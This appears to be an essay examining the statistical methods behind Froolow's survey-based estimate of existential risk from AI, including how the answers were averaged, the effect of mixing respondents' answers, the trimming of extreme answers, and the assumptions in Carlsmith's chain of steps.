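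The two middle rows agree because, when the draws are independent, the average of the products tends towards the product of the averages as the number of draws grows. The arithmetic mean can therefore be calculated without sampling, by multiplying the averages. In the small case, the arithmetic means are 55% and 56.7%, which multiply to 31.2%, the same as the mean of the nine products. A commenter pointed out that this should hold for the survey too, and Froolow calculated the 9.74% in reply. Froolow attributed the small gap between 9.74% and 9.65% to skipped questions, but the randomness of 5,000 draws is enough to explain it.

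The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this property. It usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean does, on whichever side most of the numbers fall. It was well below the arithmetic mean in the earlier example of 1% and 50%, and it is well above it for 50% and 99%, at 90.9% compared with 74.5%.

In the survey, using the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean has opposite effects at the two stages. The averages for the separate steps run from 57% to 97%, and in that range the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher. Multiplying the six averages together then gives 18.7% instead of 9.74%. When the steps are multiplied first, the resulting products are mostly far below 50%, so averaging them with the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6% instead of 9.65%.

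These differences still require disagreement between respondents. If all 42 people had given the same answer to each question, every row of the table would show the same number. But disagreement alone doesn't lower the average. Someone who starts with the arithmetic mean for each step and then samples from the full range of answers will get about the same total as before.

Froolow's explanation was that high and low draws don't cancel out. That is right within a single synthetic estimate, because after a draw of 10%, five draws of 100% still leave the total at 10%. But across all 5,000 estimates, the high totals do offset the low ones in the arithmetic mean. The 7.6% of estimates above 35% contribute at least a third of the 9.65% mean, while the half below 3% contribute at most about a sixth.

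## How far the result depends on independence, extreme answers and the choice of average

Froolow's sampling mixes answers from different people, which makes sense if a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. But people may be optimistic or pessimistic about AI in general, which would affect all six of their answers. Mixing the answers can therefore produce overall estimates that few respondents would hold.

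### Splitting up one person's answers

A commenter under Froolow's essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary people. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% for each, so his is about 94%. Someone who trusts them equally and takes the arithmetic mean of their overall probabilities gets 47%.

Froolow's method would instead choose between Aida and Bjorn separately at each step, which gives 64 equally likely synthetic estimates. Only one of them uses Bjorn's answer every time, although he deserves half the trust in this example. The other 63 are all below 10%. The average answer at each step is 54.5%, so the arithmetic mean of all 64 estimates is 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%.

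| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aida and Bjorn, arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Aida and Bjorn, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Survey, arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Survey, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The 47% and 0.4% that the commenter contrasted are two different averages of the same two totals. The effect of mixing is instead the change from left to right in each row.

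The survey figures come from a test that another commenter proposed. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give about the same results as multiplying answers mixed from different respondents. Froolow ran the comparison and concluded that mixing might be lowering the result by about 50%, but didn't think an error of that size was serious when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude.

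That reply works better for the 1.6% than for the arithmetic mean, because mixing different people's answers has little effect on the geometric mean of odds. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the average logarithm of the totals, and therefore their geometric mean, is the same whichever people's answers are multiplied together. Odds are almost equal to probabilities when both are small, so the geometric mean of odds also changes little when most totals are low.

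The arithmetic mean does change when each person's answers are kept together, by almost eight percentage points. It is then 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. Skipped questions may explain part of the change, and 42 people is a small sample, but the change is probably too large to be chance.

Froolow also published a table of correlations between the answers, highlighting those with a p-value below 0.05, a common cut-off for statistical significance. More correlations met this cut-off than would be expected by chance. Most of them involved the alignment step, and more were positive than negative. Froolow accepted this as some evidence of general optimism or pessimism but did not find it alarming.

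Weak correlations can add up, though. If the six steps vary equally on a logarithmic scale and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total's logarithm doubles compared with no correlation. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to pass Froolow's cut-off, so the table might not show correlations of 0.2. Another commenter objected that Froolow should have used logarithms, since the steps are multiplied together. Answers of 0.1% and 5% are close in percentage points, but the first makes the total 50 times smaller than the second does.

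Froolow then counted the answers below 10%. Five people gave one such answer, two people gave two, two people gave three and one person gave four. Froolow thought this showed some general optimism, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the 19 low answers had fallen at random among the 42 people, about 16 people would have given at least one, rather than the actual 10, and the chance of three people giving three or more would be under 1%. Mixing spreads these answers out, so they affect nearly 40% of the synthetic estimates, compared with the totals of 24% of the respondents.

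Froolow's remaining defence was a four-step version of the model, which treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as one step and assumes that any deployed AGI has access to powerful resources. Very low totals became somewhat less common and the geometric mean of odds barely changed, so the result doesn't rely on having exactly six steps. But the four-step version is a weak test of independence, because six steps form 15 pairs and merging steps keeps each person's answers together for only two of them.

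Whether mixing is a mistake also depends on why the answers are correlated. There is a case for breaking up the pattern if it comes from people's moods or reasoning errors, but mixing throws away information if the steps really are connected. Froolow's essay gives the example that if the first AGI is a simulation of a human brain, aligning it may be easy because it already has human values. Froolow called the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations and experimented with a version that allowed for them, but thought it needed a better statistician.

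### Removing extreme answers

Another commenter asked what would happen if Froolow removed the most extreme 10% of answers at each step. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had done something similar when estimating nuclear risk, dropping the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each component. The commenter thought there was more reason to do so here, since some of Froolow's respondents might not have thought much about AI risk or had any practice at giving probabilities.

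Froolow removed the top and bottom 10% of answers for each step, about four at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, even though the cuts were symmetrical, because very low answers change a total far more than very high ones do. In the Future Fund's contest, 7% would have been on the edge of the range for the smaller prize, while 1.6% was well inside the range for the larger one.

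After the cuts, only the disempowerment step still had answers that spanned an order of magnitude. Froolow conceded that the method doesn't really apply in that case, and called this an important limitation the essay had overlooked.

But Froolow also asked whether anyone knows the other five probabilities to within a factor of ten. A commenter replied that perhaps they do, in a sense, because a convincing argument that any one of Carlsmith's steps was below 10% would probably have won the main prize, given how reasonable Beckstead found Carlsmith's numbers. Froolow answered that a best guess can be fairly high while the range around it still includes very low values. For example, a new cancer drug can look 50% better than its rivals in trials while the 95% confidence interval includes no improvement. Froolow found it hard to believe that people know more about nearly every step towards an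 AI catastrophe than a trial reveals about one drug.

The comparison with drug trials has a problem, though. A trial's confidence interval comes from patient data, whereas the low end of the survey comes from ten people, and the survey doesn't show whether they know something the other 32 don't. Removing their answers shows that the 1.6% depends on taking about two dozen low answers, out of roughly 250, at face value. It doesn't show that 7% is the right figure.

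### Which average to use

The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, though not on the contest, argued that the arithmetic mean was therefore the right average. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's 5,000 estimates is 9.65%.

In the commenter's first example, someone flips a fair coin to choose which of two biased coins to toss. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. This doesn't count against Froolow, who averaged odds, because the geometric mean of the odds also gives 50%.

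A second example does count against Froolow. Someone tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make the same bet appear to lose $11 on average.

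Another commenter applied similar reasoning to Froolow's own results. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, which therefore can't be 1.6%.

The case for the geometric mean of odds comes from research on combining forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, who recommends it as the default, cites two large evaluations in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Another advantage is that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, their geometric mean doubles too, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean may not. The geometric mean is also sensitive to very low answers. Froolow pointed out that the arithmetic mean of Aida's and Bjorn's totals, 47%, would be about the same if Aida's were 1% instead of one in a million.

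Sevilla makes an exception for models whose assumptions can't all be true, and recommends the arithmetic mean instead. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, considers someone who gets estimates of 1% and 10% from two experts and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, the arithmetic mean of 5.5% is the correct betting probability. The geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%, makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence.

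The survey answers Froolow used are forecasts, but the synthetic estimates are nobody's forecast, and Froolow describes them as worlds we might live in. Froolow wrote that the choice of average depended on whether the sampled results were still more like forecasts or had become more like outcomes. If they are possible worlds, as the essay says, the arithmetic mean is the right average for a bet.

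The argument resumed in 2023 in the comments on Schukraft's announcement of the prizes. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean, which he gave as 9.7%. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, at first suspected a "sleight of hand". On rereading, he saw that Froolow was combining survey answers, but he objected to how strongly a single answer of 0% affects Froolow's average. Froolow had already dealt with this problem when cleaning the data.

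Sevilla replied that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because if one person in ten gives a high figure, the average stays above a tenth of that figure whatever the other nine think. He thought the choice of average mattered much less than the assumption of independence, and Sanders came to agree. In the survey, however, the choice of average matters more than independence. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result from 17.3% to 2.3%, and mixing the answers then lowers it only to 1.6%.

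Sevilla would have taken each person's total risk and combined the totals with the geometric mean of odds. The survey gives two ways to get those totals. Multiplying each person's six answers leads to a combined risk of 2.3%, but the same respondents' direct estimates of the total average 23.2%. These two sets of answers are inconsistent, and Sevilla's method supports or contradicts Froolow's conclusion depending on which set one believes.

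Froolow had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and thought the distribution mattered more than either average. Froolow wrote that an essay that merely found a new way of averaging would be little better than sophistry. The commenter from the FTX Foundation agreed that distributions matter but said that the Future Fund already used them in unpublished estimates. If so, the general argument for distributions gave the fund no reason to move from 15%. Froolow's follow-up essay, written for Open Philanthropy's contest, used the arithmetic mean for each step and gave the community's estimate as 9.7%.

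### People's answers and possible worlds

Froolow's preferred conclusion, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, doesn't require choosing an average. But it treats disagreement between people as a range of possible worlds, and one commenter saw no good reason to do that.

Suppose two respondents both answer 50%. The first is certain that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, leaving a 1% risk, or very hard, leaving a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Only the second believes there are low-risk and high-risk worlds. If everyone were like the second respondent, Froolow's method would show no spread, even though they all thought the risk was either 1% or 99%.

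Froolow answered a related objection with a story about a house. A buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and plans to buy expensive insurance. Then a builder explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all the others have 1%. It is worth finding out who wired the house, because the buyer can skip the insurance if it wasn't Smith and should sell or rewire the house if it was.

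The story works because Smith either wired the house or didn't, and the owner can check. A commenter doubted that AI risk involves such objective chances. If AI risk doesn't involve them, learning more only changes a person's single estimate. The survey doesn't identify any comparable fact about AI. A low synthetic estimate may combine one person's doubts about alignment with another's doubts about disempowerment, without describing any particular way the world could be.

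The best response to the risk also depends on whether people can change what separates the safe worlds from the dangerous ones. One commenter imagined that a quarter of experts think building aligned AGI is no harder than building misaligned AGI, and three quarters think it is hopelessly hard. If the difficulty is a fixed fact, alignment research may achieve little whichever group is right. But the experts might disagree because some expect that only well-funded developers will be able to build AGI, while others expect that almost anyone will. Policies that limit who can build it could then make a dangerous world safer. The survey answers would look the same under either explanation, so a high chance of a low-risk world doesn't show that reducing the risk is less worthwhile.

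### The chain of steps

All these results take Carlsmith's chain of steps for granted, and long chains tend to give low totals. Even five steps at 90% each come to only 59%, as *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out. One commenter thought that a survey would make this worse, because some respondents avoid answers far from 50% and others don't fully take the earlier steps as given. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the second mistake can matter, using a different model with four safeguards against AI destroying humanity. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 6.25%. But if half the ways of overseeing AI rely on AI that is already aligned, oversight is 75% likely to fail once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Leaving out a safeguard makes the estimate too high, since a fifth with a 50% chance of failing would halve the original 6.25%.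 Froolow's follow-up essay allowed for two possibilities that Carlsmith's chain lacks, that a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster comes before the AI catastrophe. With dates from the same survey, this lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%.
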